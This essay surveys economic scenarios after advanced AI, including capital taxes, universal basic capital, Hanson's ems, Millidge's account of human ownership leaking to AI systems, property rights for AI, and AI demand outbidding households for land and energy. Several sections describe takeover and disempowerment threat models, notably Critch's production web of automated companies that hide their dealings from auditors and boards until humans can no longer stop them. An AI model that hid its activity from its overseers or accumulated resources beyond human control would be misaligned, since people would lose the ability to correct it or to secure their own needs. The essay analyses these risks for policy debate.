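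If savers do insist on a fixed return, a capital tax hurts workers in the long run even if they get all the revenue, because it costs them more in wages than it raises. This is a good argument against a heavy capital tax while most people live on wages. It is much weaker once wages hardly matter, because people who earn almost nothing lose little when wages fall, and the revenue gives them a share of the economy they would otherwise not have, even if the economy grows more slowly. The richest savers may also care less about returns than Albrecht assumes. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but he would rather build data centres.

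Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would tax consumption, land and pollution instead of capital. He told Benzell and Fradkin that a capital tax penalises people for spending their money later. At a 10 per cent return, $100 grows to about $1,745 in 30 years. If the government takes half of each year's return, it grows to only $432, so the saver loses three quarters of what she could have spent. If she waits one year, she loses less than 5 per cent. A flat consumption tax takes the same fraction no matter when she spends.

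Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also find that consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour, but could become inadequate later if AI systems themselves use a growing share of resources. Halperin isn't sure his preferred taxes would raise enough.

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in a simple model where capital does all the work. But it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. The saving family in the table would pay tax on the 20 per cent of its income that it spends and keep buying companies with the rest. A consumption tax is probably the better choice if the aim is to give everyone a decent living, but it does much less to limit the power that comes with owning nearly everything, which is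 why Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself.

### Shares or a cheque

Governments could pass the revenue on as money or as shares. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, while a negative income tax sets a minimum income and takes back part of the support as people earn more. Universal basic capital gives each person an ownership stake.

Imas told Patel that he worries about people depending on a cheque, because it then matters a great deal who is in power. Today most people can live on their wages if a government stops paying them, but they couldn't if labour earned almost nothing. Shareholders have a property right rather than a benefit. A government could confiscate shares too, but that would frighten rich shareholders, whereas cancelling a benefit would save them tax. This protection would be weaker if the government had issued a special class of shares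 that only ordinary citizens held.

Shares have disadvantages too. Somebody has to choose which companies' shares to hold, and Patel asks what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and a robotics company took over the market. Shares also take time to pay off, but someone who loses a job still has to pay next month's rent, so Imas expects governments to combine several schemes.

A single grant would not keep up with the fortunes of the rich either. If the translator from the previous section got $300,000 in shares, again at a 10 per cent return, she would receive $30,000 a year. If she needed all of it to live on, her holding would never grow, while the saving family's would grow 47-fold in 50 years. She might also sell her shares in a bad year, and then neither she nor her children would have a wage from which to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might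 have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, but shares she can't sell are not very different from an income.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. The New Republic supports the idea but argues that a dividend isn't enough, because displaced workers have lost an identity as well as a wage, and it wants them to stay "in the game" as owners. Citizens wouldn't normally have shares of their own in such a fund to sell or leave to their children, and whoever ran it would vote on their behalf. Half the votes could give the public a lot of influence over the companies, but only as long as the public controlled the people running the fund through elections. Trammell would prefer the government to buy shares for everyone with money from a broad tax, rather than take them from a few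 famous companies.

A reliable monthly cheque would free the translator from having to earn a living. Shares would do the same for as long as they paid enough, and she could also borrow against them to start a business, leave them to a child or vote at company meetings. Her vote at those meetings would have almost no influence. She has very little influence in a general election too, but there the richest person in the country also has just one vote, while at a company meeting he might have a billion. Small shareholders could change what a company does if together they owned a large part of it and voted as a bloc, so they would need an organisation similar to a trade union. Demand for her translations would not recover, but the other members might want her help in running the organisation.

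## People own the capital but AI systems accumulate faster

Machines never own anything in Trammell and Patel's scenario, but the economist Robin Hanson has described an economy in which they earn wages, save and run companies. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he supposes that within a century or so engineers will learn to scan a particular human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He calls this model an em, short for emulation. An em behaves as the original person would, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

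Companies can make as many copies of the best few hundred workers as they like, so pay falls until it barely covers an em's hardware, energy and cooling, which is too little for a human to live on. With no shortage of workers, the economy can grow as fast as factories can build machines, and Hanson expects it to double about every month. Humans all have to retire at roughly the same time, but they start out owning all the capital, so their wealth doubles every month too, as Hanson explained in a talk about the book. People who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or sharing beforehand. Hanson expects some places to manage this and others not to.

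Hanson describes humans in this world as marginalised, a description his colleague Bryan Caplan finds bizarre. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan asked readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets. In a later Econlib post, he asked whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars themselves.

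Caplan's comparison holds as long as humans remain the majority shareholders. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason magazine's review of Hanson's book, predicts that humans' position would weaken quickly, because ems would outwit ordinary humans and resources would flow to companies that ems control.

### A law that protects people who no longer work

Hanson responds to the fear of theft by arguing that workers today could kill pensioners and take their savings, but don't. He thinks this is partly because of affection, but mostly because workers rely on the same courts, banks and property titles as pensioners, which an attack on pensioners would threaten.

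He had made the argument more generally in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post about robots of any kind. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to looks for friends, low prices and safety from robbery, and doesn't much care what the locals value. If robots settle disputes among themselves under the same law that protects humans, humans can live comfortably on their investments in a world they no longer run.

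Caplan replied that ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance over about 100 generations, or one human year, would be around 40 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and Caplan treats each generation's risk as independent, although institutions that had survived 50 generations might be sturdier than new ones. Still, a risk that looks small to the ems could be very large for a human pensioner. Hanson answered that he was offering "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. He also thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two, and he doesn't claim to know what would follow.

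Even perfect enforcement would protect only what people own. It wouldn't stop somebody else from acquiring more.

### How owners fall behind without being robbed

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that people would lose their dominant share of the economy even if they began by owning all of it and nobody stole anything. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed huge investments, so they seemed ideally placed to own those industries. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force. Millidge gives five reasons for this decline and thinks all of them apply to AI.

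Capital once meant mostly farmland, but later came to mean factories, railways and supply chains, which earned more and could expand much faster. AI may also bring new kinds of capital, such as computing power, AI systems and things nobody can name yet, and people who own most of today's assets would not automatically own these.

Buying a little of everything might solve this, but Millidge doubts that anyone can do it. Like Trammell and Patel, he points out that much of the growth goes to young firms that ordinary savers can't easily buy into. Those firms may not need outside investors. Many early industrialists started with a small loan and one mine or factory, then reinvested their profits. If AI companies go public, as Trammell hopes, ordinary investors could buy in, but only after the early growth.

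Even the owner of something indispensable rarely gets all the value it creates. Suppose people own every computer and rent them to AI agents for $100 an hour. An agent that can earn $100 an hour with the machine keeps nothing, but one that can earn $150 keeps $50, which it can invest. To get that $50, the owners would have to charge each agent exactly what the machine was worth to it and never undercut one another. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to doing this, because they knew roughly what a field would yield. They knew much less about what a cotton mill on the same field would earn.

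Growth then compounds the losses, because whatever the agents keep starts to earn returns of its own.

Millidge's remaining reason is that shareholders struggle to control managers who know the company better than they do. Managers work inside one company, while a shareholder with a thousand small holdings has little reason to study any of them. He expects this advantage to grow when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their shareholders and coordinate better with one another. People could then lose practical control long before they lost majority ownership. This is a good reply to Caplan, because the power to replace the board helps General Motors' shareholders only if they can tell when it is doing a bad job.

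### The arithmetic of leakage

Millidge imagines that growth happens in rounds and that owners "leak" 1 per cent to newcomers in each one. In the table, people start out owning everything and the economy is assumed to double every round.

| Part of their share that people lose each round | Rounds until their share halves | Share after 10 rounds | Holdings after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90% | 926 times as large |
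| 10% | 7 | 35% | 357 times as large |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | The same as at the start |

In a single round, people's holdings grow 1.98-fold if they lose 1 per cent of their share and 1.8-fold if they lose 10 per cent. So people can lose a very large part of their share while getting much richer.

The length of a round depends on how fast the economy doubles. Hanson puts the doubling time of today's economy at about 15 years. At that pace, a 1 per cent leak would halve people's share in about 1,000 years, and a 10 per cent leak would halve it in about a century. If the economy doubled every month, the same leaks would halve it in less than six years and about seven months, respectively.

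Nobody has measured what share of new value established owners capture, but Millidge guesses that it is less than half today. If people started with all the capital and kept it, but AI systems took half of the gains on it, people's holdings would grow by half each time the economy doubled. Their share would fall below 50 per cent at the third doubling.

People get richer only if the economy grows enough to more than offset their loss of share. If it grew by 5 per cent in a round in which they lost 10 per cent of their share, they would end the round 5.5 per cent poorer.

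AI systems could also pull ahead by saving more, without any further leak. The spending family in the previous section earned 10 per cent a year and saved 30 per cent of it. Suppose all people behave like that family, while AI systems start with 1 per cent of all wealth, earn the same return and reinvest everything. The AI systems' wealth would overtake people's after about 70 years, by which time people would be almost eight times as rich as at the start.

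### What has to be true for the share to shrink

All these calculations assume that AI systems can own things and save. Hanson's ems can, but they would struggle to save on pay that barely covers their running costs. To get rich, an agent would need something its rivals can't copy quickly, such as a secret method or a head start in a new market.

Today a company owns its AI system and whatever the system earns. The comparison with the aristocracy is weak here because aristocrats did not own the industrialists. If AI systems worked loyally for their owners, an owner would be like an aristocrat who held a tenth of the land and also had a tenth of the industrialists working to make him richer. Loyal systems would also remove most of his trouble with managers who know more than he does.

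Millidge accepts much of this. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, while still allowing agents that do limited jobs under human direction. He thinks companies have little direct economic incentive to build the dangerous kind, so the outcome he forecasts is less likely to happen by default than his title suggests. He worries more about mistakes, hostile people and a gradual increase in autonomy. Grace, by contrast, expects companies to build agents because agents are worth more than tools.

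AI systems might also control wealth without formally owning it. A rich founder could leave her fortune to a foundation that AI systems run, with instructions to advance science and reinvest the proceeds. After her death, no human would receive the income or direct the spending, even though the AI systems would be doing what she asked. A few foundations like this could matter a lot if they reinvested everything for a century.

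The calculations also assume that nothing flows back to people. Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their share each round, but a tax gives them back 5 per cent of AI systems' share. People's share would then settle at one third instead of shrinking towards zero, because a tenth of one third equals a twentieth of two thirds. AI systems might also pay people for land or services, which would have a similar effect. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power and welfare states to pass on a good part of the surplus, so such a tax is plausible, at least while people still control the government.

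### What happened to Britain's landowners

Millidge says that the aristocracy "entirely failed" to keep its relative power. Britain is a useful test because its landowners mostly faced elections and taxes rather than revolutions like those in France and Russia. British landowners lost their economic lead, political power and social standing at different times.

British landowners' share of national wealth fell early, as industry grew. Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 and only a small part of it by 1910. But many landowners kept getting richer for most of the nineteenth century, because growing towns needed food, building sites and the coal under their estates. The historian W. D. Rubinstein, who studied probate records for *Men of Property* (1981), found that more than half of the very richest men in Britain were still landowners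 until about 1880, a century after steam engines began to spread.

The absolute losses mostly came later and had other causes. Cheap grain from the American prairies cut farm rents from the late 1870s, Parliament introduced heavier death duties in 1894, and many families sold land in the years around the First World War. Landowners in central London did much better than owners of wheat fields.

Landowners also lost political power slowly. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to industrial towns, and in 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high for landowners. Yet as late as 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, sat in the House of Lords. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the start of the decline to the 1880s, when Parliament extended the vote to most rural working men. In 1911 the Lords lost their veto over most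 legislation, and in 1999 most hereditary peers lost their seats.

The landed aristocracy's social standing lasted longest, and its decline is the hardest to date. Rich manufacturers bought country houses and married into titled families well after industry had overtaken land as a source of wealth. Deference weakened during the twentieth century, but aristocratic titles still impress some people who would never vote for an aristocrat.

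Millidge is right about the relative decline and about right on the timescale of 100 to 200 years. The British case also supports his view that owners can fall behind for generations while their fortunes grow. But leakage explains only part of the landowners' decline. They lost their political power largely because voters and reformers took it from them, and the country needed those people's work, taxes and military service. If AI systems can't vote, they would need some other way to displace human owners, perhaps through the companies and offices they run.

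### Whether property would stay secure

Millidge's scenario and Hanson's both need courts to keep enforcing human property rights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel rely on this without defending it. He says they assume that humans remain the main owners of capital, that humans can still invest sensibly when machines are far cleverer than they are, and that everyone respects private ownership without limit, even of galaxies. He accepts that extreme inequality among humans follows from these assumptions, but he thinks it is the wrong thing to worry about because he doesn't expect the assumptions to hold.

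The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company. It means something only if the state can notice violations and is willing and able to use force against them. An economist who assumes secure property is therefore also assuming something about who governs and who has power, which is a large part of what AI might change. Kulveit illustrates the danger of relying on many assumptions with ten that each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they are independent, all ten hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This exaggerates the problem if the assumptions tend to hold together, as many would, since a world with working courts is also more likely to have working taxes.

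Some economists answer that they are only describing what would happen to wealth if property survived, not predicting that it will. Albrecht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, admits that he has little intuition for what will happen across galaxies in 1,000 years, but thinks it is reasonable to build up from the basics. Kulveit accepts narrow models that state their assumptions, but objects when people present them as forecasts or base policy on them.

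The other answer is that even very powerful AI systems would have reasons to respect property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi develops Hanson's argument using the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't seize Alaskans' wealth partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. People would stop investing, as they did when the Bolsheviks abolished private trade after 1918. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone, even if humans contributed nothing.

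Assadi accepts that this could fail in three ways. A single AI system might become so powerful that it didn't need anyone's trust. He thinks this is unlikely because he puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. AI systems might also coordinate so well that they didn't need property rules to keep the peace. Or they might agree to respect property only when its owner is an AI.

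Governments have often robbed one group while everyone else's property stayed safe, which lends some support to that last fear. Assadi's own example is the removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s. He argues that it hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. But white Americans kept investing, because they could see a fairly clear line between themselves and the Cherokees. The line between humans and AI systems might be even clearer. Assadi's best reply is that AI systems that had developed gradually inside mixed companies, alongside human partners and customers, would have less reason to draw that line.

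### Letting AI systems own property

The law could make this cooperation more likely by giving AI systems something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the Virginia Law Review that under present law, humans and AI systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Both sides attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping the peace.

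Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefit both. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, though each would still attack if it expected the other to. According to an earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one animals have, would do little by comparison because it creates no trade.

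This depends on people having something worth buying. A comment on *AI Rights for Human Safety* at LessWrong objects that cheap copies could specialise in every task, leaving people with no comparative advantage except perhaps in entertainment where the audience wants a human. A powerful AI system wouldn't give up much to keep the $1-an-hour translator as a supplier. Assadi's version is stronger here because it relies on AI systems' need to trust one another, even if she has nothing they would buy.

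But rights that make conflict less likely also make it easier for AI systems to accumulate wealth. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would end up with all the capital if they could own it, even if they respected every human title. Without the rights, though, agents will find it hard to do business because they can't own or sign anything. Assadi suggests that companies would train AI systems to want to hand over part of their wages to repay what they cost to build. Much of the income would then flow back to human owners. But the reason for giving AI systems rights was to give them a stake in the legal order, and that stake shrinks as they hand over more of their wages.

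Barnett, who forecast that wages could fall below subsistence, is less troubled by a shrinking human share. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems kill or impoverish people, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humanity's share of wealth and influence declines while individuals live well. He compares people in the peaceful case to aristocrats who invested in industry and prospered as their class declined. He also draws a moral comparison to parents, who let their children grow up, become free and perhaps surpass them in power. He sees no good reason to deny this to an AI with a sufficiently sophisticated mind just because it isn't biological. He would still extend freedoms to AI systems cautiously, because people have far less experience with them than with children.

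Whether this is persuasive depends partly on whether AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which nobody knows. A practical worry is that humans with 0.1 per cent of all wealth would depend on AI systems continuing to respect human property, whereas parents who hand over the family business can usually count on some affection from their children and on laws that other humans enforce. Mowshowitz says he would happily let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and could enjoy it in peace, so he, too, cares more about whether the arrangement is secure than about how large his share is.

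People in this scenario could have a higher income than any generation before them and still have no role beyond ownership. Hanson imagines them with "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch. To regain a larger share, they would probably have to vote to tax or limit what AI systems own. They would have to do this while governments still answered to human voters, but most of them would be getting richer during those years and might see little reason to act.

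## AI buyers outbid people for land and energy

A household can have more money every year and still become unable to afford food and heating. Suppose it has an income of 100 and spends 40 on food, energy and housing. AI then sets off a boom that triples its income to 300. If the prices of those essentials rise fivefold, the same purchases cost 200, and the household has 100 left over. If they rise tenfold, the same purchases cost 400, and the household can afford only three quarters of them.

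This household can no longer afford its essentials once their prices have risen more than 7.5-fold. A poorer one that spent 70 of its 100 on essentials would reach that point at about 4.3-fold, even if its income also tripled. Films, software and legal advice might become almost free in the meantime, but they can't replace food or housing.

Essentials could become more expensive because the land and energy used to produce them have other uses. Suppose an acre of wheat earns a farmer $300 a year, and a company offers $3,000 a year to use the acre for solar panels that power AI systems. The farmer will keep growing wheat only if it pays as well as the panels, so either wheat becomes more expensive or the land goes out of farming. People who buy bread are indirectly bidding against the company for the land.

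*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) warns that if growth is astronomical but food stays scarce, people with a tiny relative income may not survive. It points to the role of biofuels in recent famines. In the food crisis of 2007 and 2008, motorists were in effect bidding for maize against people who ate it. American officials blamed biofuels for 2 to 3 per cent of the rise in food prices, while the World Bank economist Donald Mitchell blamed biofuels and their knock-on effects for 70 to 75 per cent. All those buyers were human, so people can be priced out of food even without AI. Machines could make this worse by adding buyers whose demand keeps growing after people have had enough.

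### An economy with two kinds of customer

Economists usually treat machines as things that people buy. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats humans and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both absorb part of what the economy produces in order to maintain themselves and multiply. Humans absorb food, for example, and machines absorb electricity. In symbols:

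X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

Humans absorb X_h of total output, Y, and machines absorb the rest, X_m. L_h and L_m are the labour of each, and A_h and A_m are the productivity of that labour. T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Each population grows or shrinks depending on how much its members absorb.

If a machine absorbs two units of output a year and adds only one, somebody else must get less to keep it running. If it adds five, the other three could support more people. Korinek calls machines symbiotic in this case. But because T is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and eventually less than it absorbs.

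How much goes to humans then depends on who controls the resources. AI systems could gain control by starting with some wealth, being more productive or patient, outwitting people, or using force. A computer virus already takes resources without paying for them or being conscious. At the extreme, Korinek finds that an economy of machines could keep going with no humans in it.

He also expects prices to fall faster for the things machines need than for the things people need, because meeting people's needs takes more human labour. An economy could therefore grow very fast when measured by the goods machines use, while the household in the example saw little improvement.

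The Darden School of Business summarises two scenarios from Korinek's work with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. In one, the richest people enhance their own intelligence until they are effectively a separate species. In the other, autonomous machines separate from humanity. In both, ordinary people lose a Malthusian race, a competition for the resources each population needs to survive and multiply. Each generation of chips gets more computing out of the same energy, while a human body still needs about as much food as ever.

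People would hardly notice the competition at first. AI would mostly raise the price of things like silicon, which few people want for themselves, and humanity as a whole would gain from cheap goods. Competition for land and energy would come later. Even then, the human population could shrink without anyone starving, if enough couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education for two children. But a falling population wouldn't prove that AI competition was the cause, since birth rates in most rich countries fell below replacement level long before AI systems began buying things.

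### When the machines are the customers

Most AI agents today buy things on someone's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes demand for such agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent for what it gets them. When an agent orders a family's groceries, for example, the family is the customer.

In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek argues that AI agents are becoming stakeholders in the economy and are no longer just tools. But an agent that buys someone's groceries has no stake in them, so being an agent isn't enough to make the demand its own. Korinek's best current examples are technology firms such as Google and Facebook, which absorb more and more of the economy's resources. But Google's computers answer people's searches and its profits belong to shareholders, who can spend them on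 houses, so an ordinary technology boom explains its spending as well as Korinek's account does.

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagines a battery company losing its ties to human wishes one at a time. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program, and each change raises profits. By then only its customers, and perhaps some shareholders, still tie it to what people want. Finally an algorithm owns the company too. If its customers were also companies of this kind, nobody could trace its purchases back to anything a person wanted.

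Demand is the machines' own if it serves no living person's wishes and no living person can redirect the money. Some cases fall in between, such as a company whose human shareholders have no idea what it is doing. A hungry household is just as hungry whoever outbids it, but it has more ways to respond to a human owner. A human owner pays taxes, cares about his reputation and may eventually have enough, while a company that owns itself and reinvests everything never reaches that point.

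*AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers some evidence that AI agents can start to behave like customers. In its experiments, agents produced resources, traded them and helped one another temporarily, although nobody had told them to pursue economic goals. But the experiments were designed so that energy was scarce and agents needed it to keep running. The results make it more plausible that agents with something to lose would compete for resources, but they don't show that companies will build such agents or let them keep what they earn.

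### Companies that trade with one another

In the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how an economy might gradually stop serving its human customers. In his story, companies adopt software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Highly automated firms negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. Mining, construction, property and power companies, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

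For a long time this goes very well. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods are cheap. Low prices also protect the companies in court, because American competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies that auditors can't follow, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time this is clear, people depend on the companies' factories and can't stop the companies, which gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

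Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story and compare the web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and poisons swimmers as a side effect. They blame competition and people's failure to agree on when to slow down. Even in their best case, shutting the web down brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, because people have come to rely on it for basic needs.

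In Korinek's model, people lose land because they are outbid, so more money would help. The story involves a different kind of loss. Nobody sells the atmosphere, so people can't protect it by outbidding a polluter. They need laws and a government able to enforce them. Oxygen is the least plausible of the story's three losses, since burning all known fossil fuels would use up only a few per cent of it. Farmland and fresh water are much easier to ruin.

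A company that served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and it would have good reason to keep them supplied with water. The story requires each board to accept a little less control because its rivals already have, until no board has any. One commenter on Critch's essay objects that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Governments could also step in. They have regulated companies over far smaller threats than human extinction, and a few large countries might be able to stop the web if they acted while they still controlled it.

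Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also think people could fail to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, particularly if the systems could use these more profitably. Companies might also stop making things for people. Consumers now account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy. If that share became tiny, the firms that make tractor parts or maintain water pipes could find better customers. Goods that take a lot of resources to make would get expensive first, and some necessities might then disappear, while virtual entertainment stayed cheap.

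Companies already neglect people with little money. Drug companies, for example, do little research on several tropical diseases that affect hundreds of millions of poor people. But AI could make it cheaper to serve small markets, because a robot workshop might make one tractor part at a time. People would then go without these goods only if resources such as steel and electricity were too expensive for them.

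In the third mechanism, markets become too fast and complicated for people to follow. This alone wouldn't leave anyone hungry, but people would find it harder to notice the other two problems in time to vote for a remedy.

### Why a 5 per cent share is only partly reassuring

Natural resources earn 5 per cent of world income, which suggests that land and energy aren't seriously holding back the economy yet. If they were, their owners should be earning a much larger share. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but think it could stay low for a long time.

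Land prices can still rise when land's share of total income is low. If the economy grows tenfold while that share and the number of acres stay the same, each acre earns ten times as much. A family can keep up if its income also grows tenfold, but not if it only triples.

Most of the price of essentials, however, pays for things other than land, energy and raw materials. American farmers get about 15 cents of each dollar that shoppers spend on food, and the rest pays for costs such as processing, transport and shops. Suppose that, of the 40 the household spends on essentials, 10 pays for land, energy and raw materials and 30 pays for labour and machinery. If resource prices rise tenfold and AI cuts the other costs by 90%, the total is 103, which the household can easily pay out of 300. Resource prices would have to rise about 40-fold before its essentials cost 400.

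Supply can also grow, because high prices encourage people to find new deposits, get more from each field and switch to substitutes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after allowing for inflation. Simon won, even though the world gained more than 800 million people. The bet shows that more buyers don't always mean higher prices, though Simon would have lost in some other decades, and land is harder to replace than copper.

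### How far growth has to go

The land needed for solar power gives a rough idea of the physical limits. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If solar farms produce 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, covering a tenth of the world's land with them would supply about 150 terawatts, 7.5 times today's use. A tenth of the world's land is nearly as much as all its cropland, so the table uses that share as the point where energy could start to compete seriously with food for land.

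| What happens | Growth needed | At 3% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms cover a tenth of all land, with no gain in energy efficiency | 7.5-fold | 68 years | 8 years |
| The same, but each unit of output takes a tenth as much energy | 75-fold | 146 years | 16 years |
| Resource prices rise 40-fold, with fixed supply and a constant 5% share | 40-fold | 125 years | 14 years |

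The figures in the first two rows are probably too low, because they leave out nuclear power and solar panels at sea or in space. Developers would also use deserts before wheat fields. The third row uses a pessimistic assumption about supply, but its figure for the share may be too low, since the share would rise if land and machines are gross complements. If the share rose to 10 per cent, 20-fold growth would be enough.

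The planet's limited size alone is unlikely to make land or energy unaffordable for ordinary households this century if the economy grows at familiar rates. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, this could happen before a child born at the start of the boom left school. But slow construction or equipment shortages could prevent such rapid growth.

### Rations and reservations

Korinek proposes that governments pay everyone a subsistence income, steer technology in a direction that suits people, or create a "human reservation", in which only humans hold property rights to scarce resources.

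A subsistence income has to keep up with the price of essentials. In the tenfold example, a household that received 300 would need at least another 100. A right to a fixed amount of electricity or a place to live holds its value however much AI systems bid. Britain did something similar in the Second World War, when it rationed basic foods so that rich families couldn't buy up the supply.

People would have to be barred from selling these rights. Otherwise AI systems might offer very good prices, many people would sell, and their grandchildren would have nothing left. The history of American Indian reservations supports this concern. In 1887 Congress began to divide tribal land into individual plots, which owners could eventually sell. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres, partly through such sales and partly because the government sold off land it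 declared surplus. Any reservation faces this second danger, because whoever grants the rights can usually take them back.

A ration would feed people without giving anyone a reason to want their contribution. People would still have influence if they could vote on the size of the ration and on how much land AI companies could use.

### What data centres show so far

Data centres already compete with households for electricity, although people own the companies that run them. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Their share can be far higher locally because they cluster together. In Ireland, they used 21 per cent of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban homes combined.

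The evidence on household bills is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power stations. In the auction for 2025–26 the price rose more than ninefold, and PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for most of the cost. Household bills rose much less, because they also cover other costs, but New Jersey's regulator still announced increases of 17 to 20 per cent. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster.

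Both findings make sense. A new data centre on a grid with spare capacity helps pay for the existing wires, which saves other customers money. If the grid is short of power stations, everybody has to bid for the limited supply, which raises prices. These price rises reflect construction lagging behind demand rather than the world running out of energy. Power companies can build more, but catching up can take several years, and poor households may not be able to wait that long.

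Texas has used political power to protect its grid. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off large new users, including data centres, in an emergency, and in August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals. A developer that could outbid every household in the state would still need permission to connect. But the pause doesn't take electricity away from data centres that are already running, and officials can end it whenever they choose. Developers can also build in another state, or put gas turbines beside the data centre, which reduces demand on the grid but uses gas that others might have burned for heating.

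## People keep paying for work done by humans

The translator could never charge more than the machine cost, because her clients cared only about price and quality. That cap on her pay would disappear if some of them wanted a person to do the work no matter how good the machine was.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects a lot of demand for work done by humans. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery in January 2026, he replied to Trammell and Patel, arguing that they assume people with every comfort will still envy those who own more. If envy survives abundance, he argues, people's desire for one another should too. He expects that most people will still prefer human lovers and that nobody will impress a partner with goods any robot can make. He also expects good AI art to make human art more valuable, because buyers will care where it came from. He thinks his podcast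 will keep its listeners because it comes from a particular person, mistakes included.

Thompson also appeals to history. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in farming. Two centuries later 1 per cent did, and the rest had found new and better-paid work. But the people who left the farms moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, whereas AGI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. So his case depends on people preferring humans, and even a strong preference may not create many jobs. In podcasting, for example, sending an episode to another million listeners costs almost nothing, so a few hosts can satisfy everyone who insists on a human.

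A nurse or a teacher can serve only a limited number of people at once. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas groups such jobs with art and craft in what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer pays for. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. He says nearly 50 million people work in education, care, hospitality and similar services in the United States. Many of them do things that machines can't do yet, so we can't tell from this figure how many would keep their jobs once machines could do the same work. Imas told Patel that economists don't have data on what customers would pay to keep a person in each job.

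### Four reasons to want a human

Buyers may want a human because they value personal connection, care who made what they buy, want to see people compete, or want someone to be accountable. Some of these reasons hold up better than others if buyers can no longer tell a machine's work from a person's.

A widow who pays a carer to visit is partly paying for the company of someone who knows her. If the visits became phone calls and a machine secretly took over in the carer's voice, the widow might feel just as comforted. But she would probably stop paying when she found out, unless she had come to prefer the machine. She pays because she believes she is talking to the carer, so a good enough fake could take the carer's income without changing what the widow wants, though a visit in person would be much harder to fake.

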